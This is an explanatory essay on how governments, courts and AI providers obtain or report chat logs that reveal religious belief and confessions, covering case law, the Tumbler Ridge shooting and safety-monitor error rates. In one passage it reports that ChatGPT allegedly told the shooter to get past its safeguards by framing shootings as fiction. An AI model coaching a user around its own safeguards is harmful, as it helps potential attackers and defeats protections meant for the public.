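The app Muslim Pro needs a phone's location to give prayer times and the direction of Mecca. In November 2020, Joseph Cox of Motherboard found that the app, which had more than 98 million downloads, was also sending location data to a company called X-Mode. X-Mode paid developers to include its code in their apps, then sold the data to customers that included US military contractors.

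Cox and others observed the data leaving the phones, and X-Mode confirmed that it had sold data to contractors, so both steps are well established. It is not known what the military did with the data, and nobody has shown that it used Muslim Pro's data to single out a person. Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode, and Apple and Google told developers to remove X-Mode's code.

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that X-Mode had sold raw location data that could reveal visits to places of worship, and had not told people that government contractors would receive it. X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, accepted an order that forbids them to sell or share sensitive location data, including data about religious sites. The order came more than three years after Cox's article and could not recover data that contractors already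 held. It also did not restrict the government agencies that ultimately received the data.

### The University of Pennsylvania's Jewish employees

In the most recent case, the government said it wanted to protect the people on the list. In December 2023, after swastikas appeared at the University of Pennsylvania and some staff received threatening antisemitic emails, a commissioner of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) accused the university of tolerating harassment of its Jewish employees. The EEOC, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, issued a subpoena demanding records in July 2025.

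According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Intervene* (2026), the subpoena demanded the membership rolls of groups related to the Jewish religion or ancestry, the names of employees in the Jewish Studies Program, the names of staff who had attended confidential listening sessions on antisemitism, and the notes from those sessions. It also demanded personal telephone numbers, email addresses and home addresses.

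The agency needed these substitutes because nobody had the information it wanted. American employers must record their employees' race and sex, but not their religion. According to the ruling, published on FindLaw as *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*, the EEOC first considered asking for every employee's contact details. It decided it had too few staff to call 20,000 people, and looked instead for those "aligned with the Penn Jewish community".

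The university refused to identify people without their consent. It offered to tell all its employees about the investigation so that anyone who wished could contact the agency. Higher Ed Dive reported that the university also asked the people concerned for permission and gave the agency the details of those who agreed. Five groups joined the case on the university's side, among them Jewish law students and scholars of Jewish studies. They argued that the demand would create a "centralized registry" of Jews, deter people from joining Jewish organisations and reveal people's views on Israel through the organisations they chose. They also feared that the names would be passed on, citing a 2025 executive order telling federal agencies to share data and reports that some officials had ties to antisemites.

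Some people who objected to the list still supported the investigation. In a statement quoted in WHYY's *Federal judge orders Penn to turn over information on Jewish staffers*, Goretsky, a Jewish community leader, called the EEOC's work important and hoped it could continue without a list based on religious identity.

On 31 March 2026 Judge Gerald Pappert ordered the university to comply. He thought the request was relevant because people in Jewish organisations were likely to have seen or suffered antisemitism. He found little private information in it, since the Jewish Studies Program publishes its staff's names and photographs. Federal law also punishes EEOC employees who disclose such information with up to a year in prison. He saw no evidence that the agency would share the names, and called comparisons with Nazi lists of Jews "unfortunate and inappropriate". He also rejected the religious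 freedom claim because, as Courthouse News reported, he did not think that people's own sense of being deterred substantially burdened their religion.

Pappert's order did not require disclosure of which organisation each person belonged to, a demand the EEOC had already dropped.

On the record before him, his reasoning is hard to fault. Nobody had shown that the EEOC meant harm, and an agency investigating harassment does need witnesses, some of whom will be too frightened to come forward. But the groups' strongest point is that a list made without ill intent can still be dangerous in the hands of whoever controls it next. The Dutch clerks who wrote "Jewish" on residents' cards in the 1930s meant no harm either. A criminal penalty for disclosure protects people only while the government is willing to enforce it. The university's alternative would have produced fewer witnesses, but it would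 have let each person decide whether to be on a government list.

On 27 April Pappert suspended his own order while the university appealed. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reported that he did not expect the appeal to succeed but narrowly accepted that handing over the names would cause irreversible harm. On 23 July the EEOC dropped the subpoena and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), promised not to seek the same information by other means. It did not end the wider investigation and could still sue the university, as Wiessner (2026) reports in *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*.

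The faculty association continued its appeal and, on 6 October, a federal appeals court vacated Pappert's ruling, so it no longer has legal force. Unglesbee (2026), in *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’*, credits the association with the victory. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Federal appeals court tosses old ruling in EEOC lawsuit against Penn* (2026) reports that the government can no longer cite the ruling as a precedent for seeking people's contact details by religious affiliation. Courts often vacate an order when the dispute behind it has ended, so this doesn't settle whether Pappert was right. Another agency could ask another judge the same question.

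### What carries over to chat logs

In Oregon, the Netherlands and the prayer app case, one party collected information for an ordinary reason and another found a different use for it. Chat logs are very vulnerable to this kind of reuse. A provider may store a convert's question about fasting for years to train a model or investigate abuse, and a later owner or government will find it there whatever the original purpose was. European law restricts new uses of old data, but a government may ignore such limits, as the occupiers of the Netherlands ignored Dutch privacy expectations. Destroying records prevents their reuse, which is why the Dutch resistance tried to burn the registration cards.

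Officials also gain power by combining records. High electricity use or a missed prayer means little alone, but becomes meaningful when the Xinjiang platform links it to a person's name, address and travel history. Chat logs are easy to link because the provider usually holds the user's name and contact details, and readers can often recognise people even without them.

The police in Xinjiang and New York had to infer belief from behaviour, as the EEOC did from club membership. People who write to chatbots often state their beliefs directly, as the convert does. An AI model can guess the beliefs of people who reveal less, though perhaps badly, as the test on Indian users suggested. Poor accuracy would not necessarily protect anyone. The Xinjiang authorities were willing to detain people on evidence as thin as an accidental click, and a wrongly labelled user might be unable to discover the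 label or correct it.

Chat logs would be a poor source for a complete list of a religious minority, because nobody has to use a chatbot and people can ask one about a religion they don't follow. The Dutch registers, by contrast, covered every resident, and the police in Ürümqi could make people install an app. Logs would be much more useful against someone the police already suspect, as the tape was against Hale, because they might contain years of that person's doubts, plans and regrets in their own words.

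Using a provider in another country also offers some protection, at least for now. The German occupiers of the Netherlands took over offices in a country they controlled, but a provider abroad can refuse a foreign government, and it may have lawyers and a reputation to protect. This helps a Uyghur in Germany who uses an American chatbot more than someone in Xinjiang who uses a Chinese one, since Chinese companies must cooperate with the security services.

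Searching a large number of logs is also now cheaper than any of these earlier methods. The New York police had to send officers into cafés to learn much less than such a search could reveal. The file fingerprints that police used in Ürümqi match only exact copies, so they would miss a recording saved in another format. A language model can search by meaning, and could find a question about fasting that names no faith, in any language it handles well.

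Peter's order depended on thousands of priests, each of whom could keep quiet about what he had heard. A government that gave an AI provider the same order would need the cooperation of only one company, and could check the logs afterwards to see whether it had obeyed.

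## How do courts and governments obtain AI conversations?

An American prosecutor can read what someone confessed to a chatbot without a law like Peter's. If police investigated the man who stole from the shop, they could search his phone or serve a warrant on OpenAI. His former colleague could sue him and demand the same log. In a national security case, officials could secretly seek it from the provider.

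### The phone and the provider

Police in the United States have generally needed a warrant to search a phone since the Supreme Court decided *Riley v. California* in 2014, even if they have arrested its owner. Officers at the border claim the power to search travellers' phones without a warrant. Once a phone is unlocked, an officer can open the ChatGPT app and scroll through the chat history, and OpenAI may never learn of it.

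If police go to the provider instead, they usually rely on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law written with email and remote computing in mind. A subpoena, which prosecutors can often issue without a judge, is enough to get a user's name, payment details and internet addresses. To read the messages, police normally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. The Act sets a lower standard for some older messages, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and OpenAI's policy is to require one for chats.

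Investigators can tell a provider to preserve an account for 90 days, and renew the request once, without asking a judge. If a user deleted a confession from ChatGPT the day after OpenAI received such a request, the company would still have to keep its copy. If investigators get a warrant for the account, a judge can forbid the company to tell the user about it.

A provider may also contact the authorities without being asked. The Act lets it disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

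It is uncertain how well the Act fits chatbots. It protects data that a company stores or processes for its customers, but only if the company may not read the contents for other purposes. A lawyer could argue that chats lose this protection when the provider's terms let it train on them. If so, the police would probably still need a warrant under the Constitution, but the Act might no longer bar the provider from handing messages, including confessions, to private litigants.

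### Finding a person from a prompt

In October 2025, *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's prompts. Investigators were looking for the administrator of child abuse websites. The suspect had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts with the agent, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to identify whoever had typed them. OpenAI supplied data, but investigators had already identified the suspect by other means.

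Investigators usually get a warrant for the messages of a known suspect, but here they started with the messages to find the person who wrote them. Few people would object to the target, but a government could use the same technique to find everyone who had asked an AI how to hide a fast from their family. American courts require a warrant to describe what the police may search, which should rule out such a broad request. A country with weaker courts may have no such limit.

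Published figures cover only some of the AI conversations that governments obtain. OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information about 132 accounts. Far more people use chatbots now, so these figures are a poor guide to current levels. They also exclude chats that police read on seized phones.

National security demands are even harder to count, because the government allows companies to report their numbers only in broad ranges. The FBI can use a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, to get basic account records. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, intelligence agencies can make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. A German convert who uses an American chatbot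 to keep a question from the German government may therefore expose it to U.S. intelligence agencies.

### Twenty million strangers

In a civil lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it controls, and chat logs count as documents. A litigant who wants an opponent's chats normally has to ask the opponent, since the Act generally stops providers from answering civil subpoenas for the contents of messages. A judge can refuse a demand that goes too far. For example, a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a litigant's whole ChatGPT account.

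When the provider itself is being sued, a court can order it to produce users' chats in bulk. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chat logs, a random sample from about two years of use. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the publishers asked for more, but later offered only the chats that a search showed to be relevant. It argued that more than 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case.

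District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He thought the privacy safeguards were adequate because OpenAI would remove identifying details before handing over the logs, and a protective order would limit who could see them. He also noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the government wiretaps.

If only one chat in a thousand concerned religion, the sample would contain 20,000 religious chats. Removing the convert's name would not hide her conversion, although the publishers' experts have no reason to look for her and a protective order restrains them. She also had no say in the matter. When a ChatGPT user asked to be heard in opposition to the earlier order to preserve deleted chats, Wang denied his request.

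### The third-party doctrine

Stein's remark about voluntary messages resembles the third-party doctrine, an older rule limiting the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they hand to somebody else. The doctrine let the government get a man's bank records without a warrant in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and let police record the numbers a man dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Applied literally, it would leave every chat log without Fourth Amendment protection, because the user has handed all of it to the provider.

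In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records. Robbery investigators had obtained 127 days of one suspect's movements, nearly 13,000 location points, without a warrant. The justices held, five to four, that this was a search and normally required a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the records reveal a great deal about a person's life, including religious associations, and that people can hardly avoid creating them, since a phone connects to the network without its owner doing anything. He described the decision as narrow.

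His first reason fits chat logs well, because the convert's log reveals more than her movements would, but his second fits badly, since nobody has to tell a chatbot about their faith. A better argument for her is that her messages are content, like a letter or the words spoken on a call. The Court in *Smith* allowed police to collect the numbers partly because the device did not record what the callers said. But a chatbot provider answers the messages, whereas a phone company only carries the call. Judge Rakoff gave weight to Anthropic's privacy policy when he rejected Heppner's claim of privilege, and a prosecutor could point to similar terms in her case.

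### The man who burned a Bible

The case of Jonathan Rinderknecht shows what happens to a disclosure of conscience once investigators have it. Rinderknecht is the Los Angeles Uber driver whose chats Gilman used to illustrate his proposed privilege. Just after midnight on 1 January 2025, a brush fire started on a hillside above Pacific Palisades. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it smouldered underground until strong winds revived it on 7 January as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people.

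Federal agents arrested Rinderknecht that October. In an affidavit supporting the *Criminal Complaint* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, one agent listed the evidence that he had started the first fire on purpose. Phone data placed him within about 40 feet of where it began, but he had said he was standing somewhere else. The agent also cited his conversations with ChatGPT. Two months before the fire, he had told it, "I literally burnt the Bible that I had", and said that he felt liberated. He had also asked it for a painting of a burning forest, with the rich laughing behind a gate while the poor tried to get in. While he was on the phone to the emergency services, he had asked it whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

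The agent did not explain how burning a Bible was relevant to the hillside fire or how he had obtained the chats. Washington Examiner's *Police arrest suspect in connection to deadly California Palisades Fire* reported that investigators had collected one ChatGPT image from the suspect's digital devices, which suggests that they did not need to get that image from OpenAI. They also did not need ChatGPT to learn about the Bible, because the suspect had written to a relative in August 2024 that he had burned it.

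Before the trial, Judge Anne Hwang excluded the Bible evidence as prejudicial. The Associated Press (2026) reported that she also barred the AI-generated pictures of a burning city, but not every mention of them. Jurors heard that the defendant had repeatedly asked for such images and had sworn at the chatbot when it objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026).

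The Bible came up again on 12 June, after Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, got an agent to agree that his client never searched for ways to start a fire. Prosecutors argued that this opened the door to evidence about the Bible and a later threat to burn down his sister's house. Haney replied that burning one's own Bible is "an expression of religious protest" and not arson, according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*. Hwang kept the evidence out but forbade Haney to tell jurors that his client had no history of burning things, so the message still limited what the defence could argue.

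The jurors split 10 to 2 for acquittal, and Hwang declared a mistrial. TechSpot (2026) reported that one juror said the chats proved nothing and that she talked to the bot all the time herself. She was angry that prosecutors had treated the defendant's use of ChatGPT as a character flaw. Laurie Levenson, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026), thought prosecutors had overrated this evidence.

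Prosecutors cut the case from three charges to two in August, and the retrial began on 2 November, according to Abel (2026) in *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles*. On 20 November, a new jury convicted Rinderknecht of both charges. He faces five to 40 years in prison, and the judge will sentence him on 17 March 2027. Jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence, according to Eastman (2026) in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, so the verdict does not prove that the chats persuaded the second jury after failing to persuade the first.

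The meaning of the cigarette question changed between the two trials. In 2025 the agent had ruled out smoking as the cause and read the question as an attempt to plant an innocent explanation. *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Haney's complaint that prosecutors at the retrial put forward the cigarette as a possible cause after all. On that theory the same words look more like a worried admission, and a chat log doesn't record why somebody typed them.

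The Bible message was weaker evidence than the cigarette question. Together with the text to his relative, it is good evidence that he burned a book and was glad of it, and prosecutors could have used it to rebut a claim that he had never deliberately set fire to anything. But it could not show that he was on the hillside or what he did there, and it did not fit the motive prosecutors proposed, which was resentment of the rich. American rules of evidence forbid using someone's earlier acts to argue that he is the kind of person who would commit the crime, and without that argument the message has very little to do with the fire. Its main effect on a jury might have been to offend jurors who revere the Bible.

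Hwang's ruling protected the fairness of the trial but not the defendant's privacy, because the government had already put the message in a public complaint and newspapers had printed it months before the jury was seated.

### What a German court would ask

German law goes further by considering what a person wrote as well as who holds it. The Federal Constitutional Court recognises a core of private life that the state may not intrude on, however serious the crime. In a 2004 ruling on hidden microphones in homes, it held that police must stop listening when a conversation turns to matters within this core and must delete any recording of them. Conversations with clergy for spiritual support can fall within the core. The code of criminal procedure now applies similar rules to phone taps and secret searches of computers.

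Statements about specific crimes fall outside the protected core. In 1989 the court considered whether a trial court could use the private notes of a man convicted of murder, in which he had written about struggling with his urges before the killing. The eight judges split evenly, so the conviction stood.

Under this approach, a German court might well exclude Rinderknecht's message about the Bible, because it concerns his own relation to God, but not the question about cigarettes. There would be a strong case for protecting the convert's chats. The man's confession is harder because it is both a prayer for forgiveness and an account of a theft. The rule also has a practical weakness, because someone usually has to read a chat to determine whether it is protected from being read.

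### Data the provider cannot hand over

Several designs limit what a provider could hand over, and each makes training and monitoring harder to some degree.

| Design | What the provider could still hand over | Training use | Safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Chats not yet deleted, or under a legal hold | Possible before deletion | Possible before deletion |
| Temporary chats | A copy, for up to 30 days at OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't train on them | Works as usual |
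| Processing on the user's device | Account or download records, if any | None, unless the user sends a chat | Only by software on the device |
| End-to-end encrypted history | Scrambled text, account details and times | Not from the stored history | Only while the model is answering |
| Sealed server hardware | Account details and times | None, unless the user sends a chat | Only by software inside the hardware |

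Short retention periods are the easiest protection for a provider to adopt and for a court to suspend. The 2025 preservation order also covered temporary chats, so users who had chosen them for delicate questions got less privacy than they had been told to expect.

End-to-end encryption works well for messages between two people because only their devices hold the keys. With an ordinary chatbot, the other end is the provider's server, and the model has to process the question in readable form to answer it. A provider can encrypt the history afterwards with a key that only the user holds, as the Swiss company Proton does with its chatbot, Lumo. A court could still order a company to start recording new information. In 2021 the Swiss authorities made Proton log the internet address of a French climate activist who used its encrypted email service.

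Sealed server hardware is meant to close this gap. The user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running in a protected area of a server, then encrypts the question so that only that area can open it. The server answers and then discards the text. Apple announced such a system in 2024, and Meta followed with one for WhatsApp. The protection is strong, but in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers extracted secrets from leading chips using cheap equipment, and providers have physical access to servers in their own buildings.

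Processing chats in a sealed area mostly makes safety harder. A classifier inside it could still refuse a dangerous request, but if it could also report users to the provider, a court could demand the reports. Engineers would also find it harder to spot the classifier's mistakes, because nobody could look at the chats.

Governments can also pressure companies to weaken these designs. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users, after the government reportedly gave it a secret order to provide access. The designs also don't protect what is saved on a phone once police have the phone itself. Rinderknecht had recorded his own screen while he asked ChatGPT about the cigarettes, so investigators would have had that question even if the provider had kept nothing.

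## Should safety monitors read confessions, and when should they report them?

An AI provider may send a chat to the police before they ask for it. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement about possible violence between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Governments asked the company for the contents of conversations 146 times in the first half of that year, based on the counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The periods differ and one request can cover several accounts, but chats now seem to reach the police through voluntary reports at least as often as through government requests.

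Software that looks for danger has to read confessions, since people confess to violence as well as theft. The harder decisions are when a person should read them too, and when that person should call the police.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors chats. Software scans them with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and file fingerprints. When it flags something, a trained reviewer reviews the chat alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a smaller group for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help that group with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

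A flag on one message therefore exposes much more than that message. If the man's confession of theft set off a false alarm, a reviewer might read all the messages around it to find out what he meant.

OpenAI has not always put the risk of death above privacy. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

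Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she shared with Claude. Anthropic's reviewers had flagged a conversation in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

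Another Florida case shows a report working as intended. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI told the FBI. Officers found that she was already afraid of him and had kept many of his harassing messages. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which drew on USA Today's coverage.

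The outcome in Brazil is less clear. Rijo describes a farmer whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information on to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

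The lawyer also complains that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and a Florida officer said the file in the former girlfriend's case also lacked the chatbot's replies. An admission can mean something different when it answers a leading question, and the Nordic chaplains found that chatbots ask a lot of questions. Anyone who reports a confession should therefore include the chatbot's side of the conversation.

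### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. Police allege she also injured about 25 people, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports.

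OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Its software had flagged the account, and human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not done so because the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it then required. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

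So the classifier worked, and the failure came afterwards. Banning her without telling anyone also caused OpenAI to lose track of her, because it did not recognise her when she came back. Nobody can know what the police would have done with a tip eight months before the attack.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that the company can call the police even if a user has not mentioned a target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

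Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and staff and students filed thirty more in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued as well, over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the private suits, and its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

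On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, without the parts about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the logs sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Corley answered that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. But people Van Rootselaar mentioned may not know they are in her chats, just as Daniel in flat 4 does not know he is in the convert's.

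She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to seal documents, but if other judges rule that the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, its limits on voluntarily giving messages to the police wouldn't apply either. Little except OpenAI's own policy would then stop it from reporting an old theft.

The lawsuits would lead a cautious legal department to report more users. A company that stays silent before a killing may face dozens of suits, while a person it wrongly reports may never learn who reported them. But silence may not have been OpenAI's worst mistake. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by describing shootings as fiction. If so, a refusal from the model would have helped without anyone having to read a confession.

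### What the law asks of clergy

Clergy have long faced a similar choice. Every American state has mandatory reporting laws, which require some people, typically teachers and doctors, to tell the authorities when they suspect child abuse. Many states include clergy, and most of those exempt what clergy hear in confession.

Arizona's exemption led to the most important recent ruling. Around 2011 a father told his bishop in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints that he had sexually abused one of his children, and repeated it in front of his wife. The bishop urged the couple to go to the police and asked the father for permission to report the abuse. The next bishop held a disciplinary council, heard the admission again and excommunicated the father. Neither bishop told the police. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the abuse had continued for years after the first confession.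 Federal agents discovered it in 2017 when they found a video of it online. The father killed himself in jail before his trial, and the mother went to prison.

Three of the children sued the Church and the bishops for failing to report. A trial judge ruled against them, an appeals court revived the case, and on 30 July 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Church. According to *Doe v. The Corporation* (Lopez, 2026), the exemption requires that a member of the clergy receive a confession or other confidential communication in that role and in the course of the church's discipline, and determine that silence is "reasonable and necessary" within the religion.

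Lopez held that the First Amendment generally bars judges and juries from asking whether the bishops applied their doctrine correctly. The Church also decides who its clergy are and, for the most part, what it treats as confidential, so the wife and the lay council members could hear the admissions without ending the exemption. Courts may still step in where there is fraud or collusion for a secular purpose, such as escaping liability, but Lopez found no evidence of either.

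Abuse Survivors Coalition's *AZ Supreme Court Decision on Mandatory Reporting* (2026) calls the ruling "reckless, irresponsible, and harmful" and argues that churches have money and reputations to protect. Gutiérrez's *Church doctrine, not courts, define confession says Arizona Supreme Court* reports that SNAP, another survivors' network, objected that "denying the safety of a child should not be the price" of religious freedom. Their criticism is hard to answer on one point, since the person who decides whether silence is necessary belongs to the institution that a report might embarrass, and a child would struggle to prove collusion.

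The Catholic dioceses that supported the Church relied on the dilemma of a priest who must either break the seal of confession or be punished. Defenders of the seal often add that abusers who expect a report won't confess, so the state would learn nothing and the priest would lose his chance to persuade them to stop. In the Arizona case, the bishop tried persuasion and failed. That doesn't show that persuasion always fails, since its successes don't become public.

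In May 2025, Washington State Governor Bob Ferguson signed a law requiring clergy to report child abuse, with no exemption for what they learn in confession. Catholic bishops and Orthodox churches sued separately, and the US Justice Department sided with them. In July, days before the law took effect, federal judge David Estudillo blocked the state from applying it to confession. He accepted that protecting children was a compelling aim, but noted that the state still exempted some other people who learned of abuse through privileged conversations.

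The state settled in October 2025. Prosecutors agreed not to enforce the reporting duty for abuse that clergy learn of solely in confession or its equivalent in another faith, but clergy in Washington must still report abuse they learn of in other ways. Quang Nguyen, an Arizona legislator, later relied on the Washington case when he refused a hearing to a bill that would have ended Arizona's exemption in cases involving minors. Gutiérrez quotes him calling the bill unconstitutional. One district judge's preliminary order, followed by a settlement, is weak support for that claim, although the Arizona ruling gives him more.

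Providers can use very little of the churches' winning argument, because it relied on the religious freedom of the clergy rather than the privacy of the person confessing. Lopez wrote that a companion rule on testimony "does not protect the penitent's privacy rights". The practical argument does apply to chatbots, since people might stop confiding in one that reports them. But the evidence that legal secrecy makes people more candid is as weak here as it was for an AI privilege.

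Federal law also requires American providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, and OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. That duty mainly covers images, trafficking and enticement, so a typed admission of past abuse may fall outside it. But a few states, including Texas and New Jersey, require everyone who has reason to suspect child abuse to report it. A human reviewer in Texas who reads a confession of abuse might therefore be legally required to report it, while a classifier would not.

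### Three versions of one confession

Suppose the man who stole from the shop adds a sentence before he asks whether God forgives him. In one version he writes, "I still beat my son when I drink." In the other he writes, "The man they fired has found out, and on Friday I'm going to kill him." The table applies each rule to the three messages. For the clergy rules, it assumes he said the same words to a priest in confession.

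| Rule | The old theft | "I still beat my son" | "I'm going to kill him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal of confession | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Arizona's reporting law | No duty | Report, unless the priest determines that his faith requires silence | No duty |
| Washington's law as passed | No duty | Report | No duty |
| Washington's law since the settlement | No duty | No enforcement | No duty |
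| OpenAI's policy | No report | Probably a report, if reviewers believe him | A report, if reviewers believe him |
| Gilman's proposed privilege | Disclosure, read literally | Disclosure | Disclosure |

The reporting laws concern children, so they don't require anyone to report a plan to kill an adult, although other laws might. OpenAI's policy is better suited to a message about such a plan than any of the reporting laws.

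Reporting the old theft would mainly serve to punish the man. A past wrong isn't always over, though. The colleague who lost the job still has a grievance, and in Father Towle's case two innocent men were in prison. But a reviewer at OpenAI can't establish whether the theft happened, and a chatbot can, without telling anyone, urge the man to put things right, much as clergy do.

The case for reporting is strongest for the son, because he may be unable to seek help himself, the harm will probably happen again, and his father has described it as fact. The threat to kill is more serious but harder to interpret, because people also write such things in anger, as fiction or in fear of their own thoughts. A person should judge it quickly, and only a few of these chats should need that review.

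### A thousand false alarms

Real threats are much rarer than religious messages, so a classifier that looks for threats would probably raise far more false alarms per correct detection than one that looks for religious messages. Suppose people type a million confessional chats and ten of them contain a real threat. A classifier that catches 90% of threats will flag nine of the ten. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 chats, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged chats will contain a real threat.

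At five minutes each, one reviewer could read them all in about two working weeks. The burden would fall on the thousand people whose confessions the reviewer reads. These would be among the most private chats of the million, because the classifier picks out violence and guilt. One might come from a widow praying for God to strike down the driver who killed her husband, and another from a veteran confessing to what he did in a war. Others would come from people with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which people often feel driven to confess violent thoughts that horrify them. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person, which would be cruel to someone with this disorder.

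If the reviewer recognises 90% of the real threats but also believes 2% of the false alarms, the police would receive about 28 reports, 20 of them about harmless people. Some readers will accept this to possibly save eight lives, and a thousand private readings by someone bound to secrecy may well be justified. But twenty mistaken police visits would do much more harm than those readings, particularly if a family learns of a relative's conversion through one of them.

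These rates are invented, and the real ones are not public. Rijo points out that OpenAI published its 200 referrals without saying how many chats they came from or how many led to charges. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

### Errors on religious text

Safety monitors will probably raise more false alarms about people of some faiths than others. The closest recent evidence comes from software that detects hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, with five million queries. The services often treated a group's name as a sign of hate. They flagged too much harmless text about Muslim, Jewish, Black and LGBTQ+ people, and they missed hatred worded indirectly. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly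 better than the rest.

Arabic adds difficulties of its own. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports interviews with 22 experts who build detection tools for four languages or dialects, including North African Arabic. The experts attributed the tools' problems to low investment and methods designed around English, which more data alone would not fix. In 2022, an outside review commissioned by Meta found that the company had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. In 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, criticised how the company handled "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had removed more posts over this word than over any other, although people also use it to speak respectfully of relatives who died in accidents or wars.

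All of this evidence concerns public posts, and mostly hate speech. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of the classifiers that look for violent plans in private chats. But those classifiers could make the same error when a man asks a chatbot to help him write a prayer for his cousin, a shaheed.

Even a small difference in error rates would matter. About 45% of ChatGPT's religious requests concern Islam. If the same share of the million confessions concerned Islam, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of those chats and 0.1% of the others, it would produce 900 false alarms from chats about Islam and 550 from the rest. Reviewers would then see Muslims mostly in alarms about violence, which could bias their judgement too.

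### Which safeguards would help

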